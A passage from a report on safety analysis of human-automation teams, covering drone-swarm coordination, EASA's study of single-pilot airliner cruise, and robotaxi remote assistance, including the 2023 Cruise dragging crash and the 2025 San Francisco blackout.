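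The study varied which team members had which information and when they checked on one another. No type of monitoring was perfect, and accuracy varied greatly with both factors. Checking also created more work and required the team to share more data. When team members became busy, they postponed their checks until it was too late to help.

A missed battery check usually has no consequences, because most batteries are fine, whereas a missed delivery causes an immediate complaint. The team can therefore lose this barrier without anyone noticing. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new operations may need something like the rules for airline crews, which explicitly require pilots to monitor each other.

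The simulation used computer models of team members, so it can't predict how often real people would miss the battery. It is still useful for comparing designs because it can show that moving a task from one teammate to another changes the probability of failed recovery.

### Coordination in a drone swarm

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of real operators on a five-day course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Trainees spent a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days flying. They managed up to three drones, taking turns as mission operator, who assigned tasks, and vehicle operator, who handled launches, landings and batteries.

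The researchers used STPA-Coordination, another extension of STPA. It came out of doctoral research at MIT in 2017, and *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (2025) had already applied it to teams of people and machines. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions across nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These elements overlap with Kopeikin's nine dynamics but are a separate list.

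Stensrud and colleagues concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. They followed the syllabus and guidelines in both. The course nevertheless revealed three problems:

- Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a suggestion from a colleague, especially when they were changing roles. This delayed some tasks.
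- Alerts such as "new detection" worked, but sometimes came so often that operators missed information or responded late.
- Operators were unsure which sensor the drones would give priority to, and whether a drone would continue with its task.

The drones' automatic fallbacks worked reliably when a drone lost its link or its battery ran low. The problems arose in interactions between people, or between the operators and drones that were behaving as designed.

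The researchers proposed clearer displays of task status and authority, more varied training scenarios and stronger fail-safe functions. They conclude that these changes directly improved coordination, but report no measurements of operators before and after the changes. They had seen the coordination problems before they applied STPA-Coordination. The study therefore shows that the method can organise known problems and turn them into design requirements, but not that analysts would have predicted those problems by using it.

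### Whether the methods predict accidents

Researchers have mostly evaluated these methods by counting the scenarios each one finds, or by showing that a new method finds some that an older one missed. They have rarely checked whether those scenarios later happened. The collision of the naval vessel whose operators had ignored an STPA is one of the few cases in which an accident followed an analysis, and Leveson's own group judged whether the accident matched the analysis.

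The shortage is partly unavoidable. Kopeikin notes that few systems with such complex teamwork are in service in safety-critical fields such as aerospace, so there are few accidents to compare with the analyses. These teams are rare partly because it is difficult to show that they are safe.

A longer list of scenarios can be more likely to include the next accident without reflecting better judgment of danger. If 200 different accidents were equally likely, a random selection of 130 would include the next one 65% of the time, while a random selection of 40 would include it only 20% of the time. A long list can also be hard to use, because STPA does not rank its results.

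Long lists also take time to produce. Wijayratne (2024) described a flight-test group that used ordinary STPA. The group had little trouble defining losses and hazards or drawing the control structure, but its members struggled to agree on unsafe control actions and scenarios, spent far too long on them, lost interest and could not tell when they had finished. STPA-Teaming gives analysts even more to consider. Software can list the combinations and discard some, but people still have to judge the rest and explain how they could happen.

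Even a thorough analysis will miss some hazards. Neogi and colleagues write that when a team changes, "old hazards may gain new prominence" and new ones may appear, sometimes unnoticed until the system has been in service for a long time. They recommend introducing new teams gradually, beginning with work such as fighting wildfires or providing hurricane relief, where the public benefit could justify the unknown risk. Operators would collect data at each stage to catch problems before they caused an accident.

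Analysts could also use those data to test the methods. They could apply two methods separately before a new team started work, using each to list the ten most likely problems. People who had not seen either list would then record what went wrong, including problems on neither list. A training course like the Norwegian one would be a good place to start, because small breakdowns in coordination are much more common than accidents and the instructors already keep voice recordings, system messages and notes. The same records would show how often each problem arose and how often the operators recovered.

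## 2021 to 2026: Flying an airliner with one pilot on duty

Aircraft manufacturers proposed leaving one pilot alone in an airliner's cockpit during the cruise. Hazard analysts often have to imagine both a new team and its work, but in this case researchers could compare the new team with one that airlines had used for decades and test it in a simulator before any airline adopted it.

The proposal is called extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO). Both pilots would be on duty for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone while the other slept. The sleeping pilot would become the fallback. A more distant idea, single-pilot operations, would leave only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

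*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the manufacturers' argument that cockpits are already highly automated and that better equipment, procedures and training would help a lone pilot cope. Airlines could then fly long routes with fewer pilots, and one pilot could sleep during each solo segment of two to two and a half hours. However, Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

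*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists seven aims that Airbus set for the aircraft in 2022. The aims include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload, lowering the risk of error, and allowing a safe toilet break. The manufacturers did not tell the researchers how they would achieve these aims.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes during a quiet part of the flight, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before taking control. eMCO would make solo flying longer and routine, so part of the change is greater exposure to the hazards of flying alone.

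### Comparing the two crews scenario by scenario

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) hired a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether eMCO could be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The researchers first described how a normal crew handles its tasks and the things that can go wrong. Zon and Roelen then went through 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments.

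During a fuel leak, for example, two pilots can check each other's diagnosis and decisions. A pilot alone on duty has no one to check theirs until the other pilot has woken up, become alert and been briefed. Zon and Roelen concluded that the aircraft or its procedures would have to provide another check.

| Scenario | Both pilots on duty | One pilot asleep |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot flying collapses | The other pilot notices and takes over | Equipment must notice, keep the aircraft steady and wake the other pilot |
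| The cabin loses pressure | Both pilots put on masks | One pilot must first wake up |
| The pilot flying chooses a bad diversion airport | The other pilot can object at once | The choice may stand until the other pilot returns |
| The pilot flying needs the toilet | The other pilot takes over | The other pilot must wake up and recover first |
| A pilot returns from resting | No handover, if both stayed on duty | The returning pilot depends on a briefing |

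The first four rows describe old hazards with weaker barriers, and the last describes a new pathway.

Overlooking what the second pilot contributes can undermine an STPA. Zon and Roelen's method makes this harder to do because it starts from the existing crew's work, but it can still miss a contribution that matters only outside the 25 scenarios. They also did not estimate how often each scenario would occur or how often a lone pilot would fail to cope. Their comparison therefore shows which barriers would weaken, but not which hazard would cause the most harm.

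### The 1% rule

Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989 on incapacitated pilots. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. On-demand flights, such as charters, had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations.

The contrast is striking, but accident records may leave out on-demand flights that ended well, and the figures don't include hours flown. The 51 successes also don't prove that a second pilot almost never fails. If second pilots failed one time in 20, there would still be a 7% chance of 51 successes in a row.

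Aviation doctors rely on the second pilot when they decide who is fit to fly. Under the "1% rule", for which Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite a 2004 paper by Mitchell and Evans, an airline pilot's risk of incapacitation should not exceed 1% a year. The usual derivation has five steps:

1. Airliners should have no more than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours.
2. Medical incapacitation should cause no more than 1% of these accidents, or one in a billion hours.
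3. A risk of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour, because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.
4. Incapacitation is critical only during about 10% of the flight, mainly around take-off and landing.
5. Even then, the second pilot fails to take over only one time in 100.

Multiplying the last three figures gives the target:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Without a second pilot, the factor of 1/100 disappears. Incapacitation would then cause one fatal accident in 10 million hours, which equals the entire allowance for all causes. To return to one in a billion hours, doctors would have to lower the limit from 1% a year to 0.01%. This assumes that the aircraft could land itself if the pilot collapsed during the cruise. If it couldn't, the factor of 1/10 would disappear as well, and the limit would have to be 0.001%.

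eMCO would affect the calculation differently, because both pilots would be on duty for take-off and landing. The rule counts incapacitation during the cruise as harmless, which is reasonable when another pilot is awake in the next seat. Suppose instead that one pilot is alone for half the flight. To keep the extra risk below one fatal accident in a billion hours, the aircraft would have to detect the problem, stay under control and wake the other pilot in all but one case in 500.

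The EASA study gives two conflicting rates of pilot incapacitation. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck put the rate at 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours, while *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) puts it at up to 0.45 per million. Both cite a 2004 study of US airline pilots by DeJohn and colleagues, which counted 39 incapacitations and 11 milder impairments from 1993 to 1998, a combined rate of 0.58 per million flight hours. The incapacitations alone come to about 0.45 per million, so the lower figure is ten times too low.

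### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Milder problems are much more common than collapse. In the survey, pilots noticed "subtle incapacitation" in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the rate of incapacitation in the US study. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness. The researchers recruited pilots through airlines and unions, and those who had had a worrying experience may have been more likely to reply. Even if the figure were ten times too high, milder problems would be hundreds of times more common.

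A colleague can notice sweating, drooping eyelids or an illogical action, then ask the pilot about it. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 experiment in which a pilot simulated subtle incapacitation. Colleagues took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, averaging a minute and a half.

The researchers found no device that could match this. Eye-tracking cameras may be unreliable in changing light or when a pilot wears sunglasses, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes on their bodies. Software could check for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for long periods during cruise. The pilot could have to press a button from time to time, as some train drivers do, but this could interrupt other work and cause false alarms.

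A flight attendant could also look into the cockpit every 15 minutes. A problem that began at a random moment would go unnoticed for an average of seven and a half minutes. The attendant might miss subtle signs, and cargo flights have no cabin crew. The autopilot could keep the aircraft steady for several minutes, so late detection would be most dangerous if something else went wrong at the same time.

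### Waking the second pilot

A pilot who has just woken may be too groggy to think clearly. This state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes, and people are poor at judging when they have recovered from it.

After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds to act effectively. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Zon and Roelen could not establish whether 15 seconds would be enough. They assumed that an eMCO aircraft would start an emergency descent automatically, which would help if the pilot on duty was also slow to put on a mask.

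In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested the effects of waking a pilot in an Airbus A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of about three and a half hours' sleep. During the simulated cruise, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. Two crews completed the planned two-and-a-half-hour solo segment. For the other three, the researchers announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. Three minutes later, they simulated an engine fire.

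| Average time after the fire began | Planned end to the rest | First officer woken early |
|---|---|---|
| Crew pressed the fire button | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| Crew released the second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The crews were about equally fast at the urgent steps, and clearing the warning was not urgent. But one of the three first officers who woke early considered himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs. Only two of the three had usable sleep recordings, and both woke from light sleep. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be harder. Sleep inertia also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, so reaction times may not reflect all of its effects.

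Four of the five captains also reported high levels of fatigue during the solo segment, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. They weren't allowed coffee or snacks, which probably made them more tired. The experiment had no comparison flight with both pilots on duty throughout, so it could not separate the effect of being alone from that of the early start. One captain suggested that a tired pilot on duty could be a bigger problem in an emergency than a colleague who had just woken.

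An airline could forbid resting pilots to help until they had recovered. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested such a rule with nine crews, who each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. After the pilot on duty called for help, the resting pilot had to wait 15 minutes before taking any action or joining in a decision. Resting pilots broke this rule on 11 of the 18 flights.

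The pilots had spent the rest period in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they knew they were not groggy. Even so, several said a fixed wait would be unrealistic on a real flight, and some expected adrenaline to wake them faster. Letting pilots decide for themselves how long to wait would also be unreliable, because people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

Obeying the rule also had drawbacks. After two hydraulic systems failed over the Atlantic, one pilot continued towards Iceland while waiting for the captain to become available, which reduced the chance of diverting to Britain. In the A320 experiment, one captain deliberately worked more slowly to give the first officer time to wake up. Both pilots changed how they handled the flight because their colleague was not yet available.

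### Decisions without a cross-check

In one of the A350 scenarios, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires became ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Meanwhile, strong winds closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. One pilot missed the notice of the closure while flying alone and turned towards Lisbon. He realised his mistake only when he was explaining the decision to the captain, who had returned. The crew went to Faro instead.

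The detour would have added only a few minutes, but discovering the closure during the approach could have been much more stressful. The pilot found the error himself, which suggests a colleague can help just by requiring an explanation. Some lone pilots in the experiment talked through problems aloud, which may provide some of the same benefit.

Eight times across the 18 flights, the pilot on duty chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty. The crew later changed four of those choices. One crew did so to get a longer runway and better weather, so the original choices were not all mistakes. But if a lone pilot can start a diversion, the aircraft may spend some time flying towards an airport that the full crew would reject.

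A second pilot can also notice slips and mode confusion, or explain what is happening when a colleague is too busy to see it, as the third pilot did on the 737 MAX flight before the Lion Air crash. In the hydraulic scenario, one pilot flying alone accidentally switched off the autopilot. He noticed because an alarm went off, but not every slip triggers an alarm.

All nine lone pilots still carried out the checklists for the hydraulic failures correctly, although two rated the mental demand at the maximum of 10. The median rating was 7.9 while they were alone and 6.8 after the captain returned to duty. The pilots had a working autopilot and clear instructions on the A350's displays, and several said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

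Software could check predictable actions, such as which pump a pilot is about to switch off. A decision about where to land is harder to check, because the best airport depends on the weather, the runway, the aircraft's faults and perhaps a passenger's condition. Several pilots wanted software that would recommend an airport as a second opinion. Zon and Roelen concluded that no available technology could replace cross-checking for every task and decision.

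### Handovers and the decision to ask for help

Every solo segment would begin and end with a briefing. If the pilot on duty forgets to mention a weather warning, the returning pilot may make a decision without knowing about it. Crews already brief one another after naps and when extra pilots take over on long flights. But a briefing after two and a half hours has more to cover than one after a 45-minute nap, and in an emergency the pilot on duty may have to brief the returning pilot while dealing with the problem.

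Crews in the A320 experiment had difficulty working as a team again after their solo segments ended early. They had no set procedure for the briefing, and a good procedure might help. In the A350, the status displays helped returning captains catch up with the hydraulic failures. In the medical scenario, one returning captain initially chose Lisbon because he had missed the notice about the airport.

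Returning captains in that scenario rated their own situation awareness at a median of 49.6 out of 70, compared with 39.0 for the pilots who had been flying alone. Niedermeier and Buch suggest that the captains caught up quickly, but captains who had missed something important would not have known to lower their rating.

The pilot on duty also has to decide when to wake the other. In the medical scenario, four of the nine pilots did this after the first or second call from the cabin. The other five waited until the passenger had a heart attack. Pilots who woke their colleague early tended to have less work to do alone, but on a real flight they might have woken a captain for a passenger who then recovered. Almost all the pilots mentioned the social pressure to avoid this. The air traffic controllers in Dekker and Woods's study of free flight faced much the same double bind over when to act.

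The pressure would be greater if regulators let airlines schedule longer flights on the grounds that pilots could rest on board. Interrupting that rest could then cause the crew to reach its legal limit on working hours before the destination. A pilot might hesitate to ask for help if that would force the aircraft to land elsewhere.

The lone pilot has to stay strapped in, but healthy pilots take a toilet break about every two hours on average, and the longest solo segment lasts longer than that. A pilot who cannot wait would have to hand over to the other pilot, who might still be groggy. During the handover, one pilot could be unavailable and the other impaired, even though neither is ill.

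### EASA's conclusion

In June 2025, Zon and Roelen concluded that eMCO could not currently be shown to be as safe as normal operations. The main obstacles were detecting incapacitation, recovering from sleep inertia and replacing cross-checks. EASA published the same conclusion, but only for current cockpit designs and "within the limits of the research".

Those limits are considerable. The two experiments involved 14 crews, too few for reliable statistics. Fischer and colleagues had planned for ten crews to fly both versions of their scenario, but found only five in ten months. They did not pay participants, and eMCO was politically sensitive among pilots.

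A bigger limitation is that the manufacturers did not share details of their designs. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) lists Airbus, Dassault, Embraer and pilots' associations among the members of the study's consultation group. But Zon and Roelen repeatedly say that they could not judge a planned system because they had no details. The study is therefore better evidence about taking a pilot off duty in today's cockpit than about the aircraft Airbus wants to build. It does not show how much more dangerous eMCO would be, or that better equipment could not make it safe. The regulator still has good reason to withhold approval, because the proposal depends on equipment that nobody has shown to work.

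### Replies and next steps

In *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, Gilbert described the result as a pause in a project under way since 2021. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the RESPONSE project was also working on automation to support smaller crews and take over if a lone pilot became incapacitated.

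Pilots' associations welcomed the result, which supported their position. The European Cockpit Association had already warned that making economic gains the main goal tends to harm safety. After the report came out, FLYER wrote that the association considered the idea stalled, at least for now.

In August 2025, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) submitted *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* to ICAO. The paper goes further than the study, describing the risks of eMCO as beyond tolerable levels, although Zon and Roelen did not calculate those risks. It also cites early research as indicating that flying alone increases fatigue, but the A320 experiment could not show that being alone was the cause. The paper further objects that inexperienced pilots would spend less time learning from senior colleagues. Pilots in the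 A320 experiment shared this concern, and the effects of such a loss might take years to show up in accident records.

Simons et al. (2025) warn that a pilot who suddenly loses consciousness might be unable to wake the resting pilot, which could be catastrophic. They argue that eMCO needs reliable monitoring and automation that can keep the aircraft safe until that pilot takes over. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) adds that pilots over 60 could not be certified for eMCO, and calls for a new way to assess the risk of incapacitation. The 1% rule would be a poor substitute because it depends on a colleague being awake in the next seat.

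EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" equipment that reduces workload and monitors pilots' alertness, and introduce it on flights with two pilots on duty. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the agency had already postponed its 2027 target in January 2025. Under the new schedule, a decision on smaller crews will come no earlier than 2030.

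Introducing the equipment this way would let airlines compare a monitor with the colleague it might replace, by recording which detected a pilot's drowsiness first and how often the monitor raised a false alarm. If the survey's rate of two cases per 1,000 flight hours is roughly right, airlines would need about 50,000 hours to collect 100 cases of subtle incapacitation. For the same number of full incapacitations, at 0.45 cases per million hours, they would need more than 220 million hours. Regulators would therefore have to judge the monitor's response to full incapacitation mainly from simulations.

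## 2020 to 2026: Driverless fleets with remote helpers

A driverless taxi has no one on board to take over in an emergency. Its own software should bring the car to a safe stop, while remote staff help with situations that the software cannot resolve. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened such a service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and now runs the largest in the United States. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and lost its California permits the next year.

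### What the remote staff do

Uber's operator in Tempe had to watch the road and decide when to step in, whereas Waymo's remote agents help only when a car's software sends a request. The software does this in ambiguous situations, and an agent looks at live pictures from the car's cameras and replies. Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes a letter in which Waymo told Congress that about 70 agents are on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo said advice arrives within seconds on average and the software can reject it. It also said the software resolves most questions on its own.

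Companies allow remote staff different amounts of control:

| Kind of help | What the person can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answer a question, choose a lane or suggest a path, while the software does the driving | Waymo's ordinary agents |
| Moving a stopped car | Prompt the car to creep out of a traffic lane | A US-based Waymo team, at 3 km/h, which had done this only in training by February 2026 |
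| Remote driving | Control the car directly | Tesla's staff, at up to 10 miles an hour |

Delays matter most in remote driving. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Markey's office on seven companies, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 13 feet in that time. Waymo reported delays of 150 milliseconds for its US agents and 250 for those overseas. These delays are less worrying when the software is steering and braking, but an agent's answer could still be out of date when it arrives. The report found no research or federal standard on how much delay is tolerable in remote assistance.

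This arrangement largely avoids the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described, because an agent has a specific question to answer. But the agent, like Bainbridge's operator in a sudden takeover, joins a situation without having followed it. The agent also can't help with a problem that the software doesn't detect, and may be busy with another car.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The newest figures come from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate totals below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

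| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |

Waymo calculates the human crash rates from police reports and mileage in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. Because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, it adjusts the human injury rate upwards. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury crashes or crashes in which an airbag deploys, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

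The human figures in this comparison include drunk drivers and older cars, so it does not show whether Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo says there are no public data to test that. The comparison also cannot adjust for time of day. Journals have reviewed the method and anyone can download the data, but Waymo has an interest in the result.

The figures also cover only crashes on surface streets, not freeways, in which something touched the Waymo car. They don't count incidents in which a Waymo car blocks an ambulance or makes another driver swerve into a wall.

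An independent study found a smaller but still large benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. The institute examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and judged which of the remaining crashes a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

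The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the Austin sample was small. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not have to publish their mileage and have not done so.

Total crashes can rise even as the crash rate falls. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the rate per million miles fell. If the cars replace human driving, total harm should still fall. There is strong evidence of a substantial safety gain on city streets, and any case for putting drivers back must account for it. But this evidence provides little information about hazards that rarely cause a collision, or about what a car does after one.

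### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with no passengers. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise (2024) later published two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

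| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
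| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Experts disagree about whether the car could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her. Koopman cites a calculation in Exponent's report that the car could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

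The cause of the second movement is clearer. The software chose its response to a collision based on where the impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the rule for this kind of side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so it moved off again.

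Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car reached 7.7 miles an hour and could have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheels had turned normally.

The designers intended the pullover to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. After a collision, however, a car should not move until someone knows where everyone is. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and investigated before driving on. Driving over a person trapped under a car is an old hazard, and removing the driver removed a barrier against it, although an imperfect one, since the Nissan's driver left the scene.

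Remote staff could have provided a replacement. One later recalled seeing the woman on the car's hood and hearing bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. But the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving, far too little time for anyone to connect, let alone understand the scene. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to move quickly because the company had been criticized when its cars blocked traffic. If so, reducing the hazard of blocked traffic increased the hazard of a car moving before anyone understood the scene.

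Waiting would have let the remote staff keep the car still and call for help, but it would not have guaranteed a good decision, since nobody in a remote office can look under a car. There is no sign that the staff called emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the crash. When rescuers reached the car, they used its communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car where it was.

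A Waymo collision near a school in Santa Monica in early 2026 went differently. According to the NTSB, the car hit a child after braking from 17 miles an hour, then stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the curb. The child reported minor injuries. The response shows how a remote agent can take over some of a driver's duties after a crash. It doesn't show how Waymo's system would have handled the San Francisco accident, because this one was much simpler.

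Cruise was slow to learn what its remote staff had seen. Quinn Emanuel found no sign that the company had spoken to the contractors who dealt with the car until an internal review more than a week later. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging from other data. Even so, according to a sworn statement by an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Cruise said that day that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance.

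On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency and that Cruise had not disclosed the pullover. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging. The law firm blamed poor leadership and did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead officials. Cruise recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned.

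### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights at major intersections across San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's cars stopped mid-ride and blocked traffic, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and created a backlog. The company acknowledged that slow responses in some cases added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

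Asking a remote helper for confirmation is sensible when a single car reaches a broken traffic light. The power cut made this precaution a hazard because hundreds of cars had reason to ask at the same time, and they relied on the same small group of helpers. Human drivers also had to deal with the dark lights, but they did not have to wait for a helper.

Stopped cars can also cause further delays. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have to move certain cars first to clear such a jam, and this is difficult if the system handles each car separately. An agent could respond correctly to one car's request and still leave it stuck behind another car waiting for a response.

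Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company then planned a fleet-wide software update to help cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", and changes to its emergency procedures and first responder training. Sending fewer requests to remote helpers should shorten queues, but it also gives people fewer chances to correct the software, so Waymo needs to know how often their confirmations prevented a mistake.

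### Why average staffing figures hide the problem

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which needs two minutes of help every five hours. The average number of helpers busy at any moment is:

cars × minutes of help per request ÷ minutes between requests

On an ordinary day, this gives 1,000 × 2 ÷ 300, or about seven helpers. If a power cut makes each car request help every five minutes, it gives 1,000 × 2 ÷ 5, or 400 helpers, even though the cars drive no worse and each request takes no longer to answer.

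Suppose the company keeps 20 helpers on duty, three times the ordinary average. If the cars' requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once less than 0.01% of the time. But during the power cut, 20 helpers can answer only ten requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 100 minutes instead of once every five. If cars stop while they wait, nearly the whole fleet will be stationary at any moment.

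If the power cut lasts six hours and happens once a year, it raises the average number of helpers needed over the year only from 6.7 to 6.9. A manager who looked only at that average, or at the typical response time, would conclude that the centre had plenty of staff.

The number of cars per agent is a poor measure of safety. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars to update their software, and two months later it reported about 70 agents on duty. That is roughly one agent for every 44 cars, but the ratio does not show whether the agents could cope with an emergency. That depends on how many cars could need help for the same reason, how long each request would take, and what the cars would do while they waited.

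For the operator who supervised a fleet of drones, every additional drone added to the workload in normal operation. A remote assistance centre, by contrast, can appear to cope easily for years until one event affects all the cars. A flood, a large public event or a faulty software update could make every car wait at once, as could a power cut. As with ships supervised from shore, an analysis of one vehicle at a time would miss this hazard, because "the car waits for advice" looks like a safe response.

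Keeping 400 helpers on duty all year for a rare power cut would be expensive. The company could instead apply one helper's answer to many cars, such as a single confirmation that the traffic lights are out across a district. If this cut each car's requests to one every 30 minutes, about 67 helpers would be enough, but one wrong answer could affect hundreds of cars. The company could also send cars to park before the queue of requests grows, as long as the cars can get there without help.

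An earthquake would be harder for robotaxis to handle than the blackout, because it could damage roads and communication links while emergency vehicles need clear streets. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should respond to the blackout by requiring some proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly.

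### Wrong answers and missing questions

A remote agent's prompt answer can also be wrong. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an example from Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and its software sent an agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past, although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

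Remote help led to an old hazard in a new way. The software had already stopped the car, and the remote helper, who was supposed to make it safer, told it to proceed. The software could reject bad advice, but that did not help. Software that requests help because it cannot determine whether the signals are active may have little basis for rejecting the answer.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The agent's location makes this incident weak evidence against using overseas staff, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations. The NTSB is still investigating.

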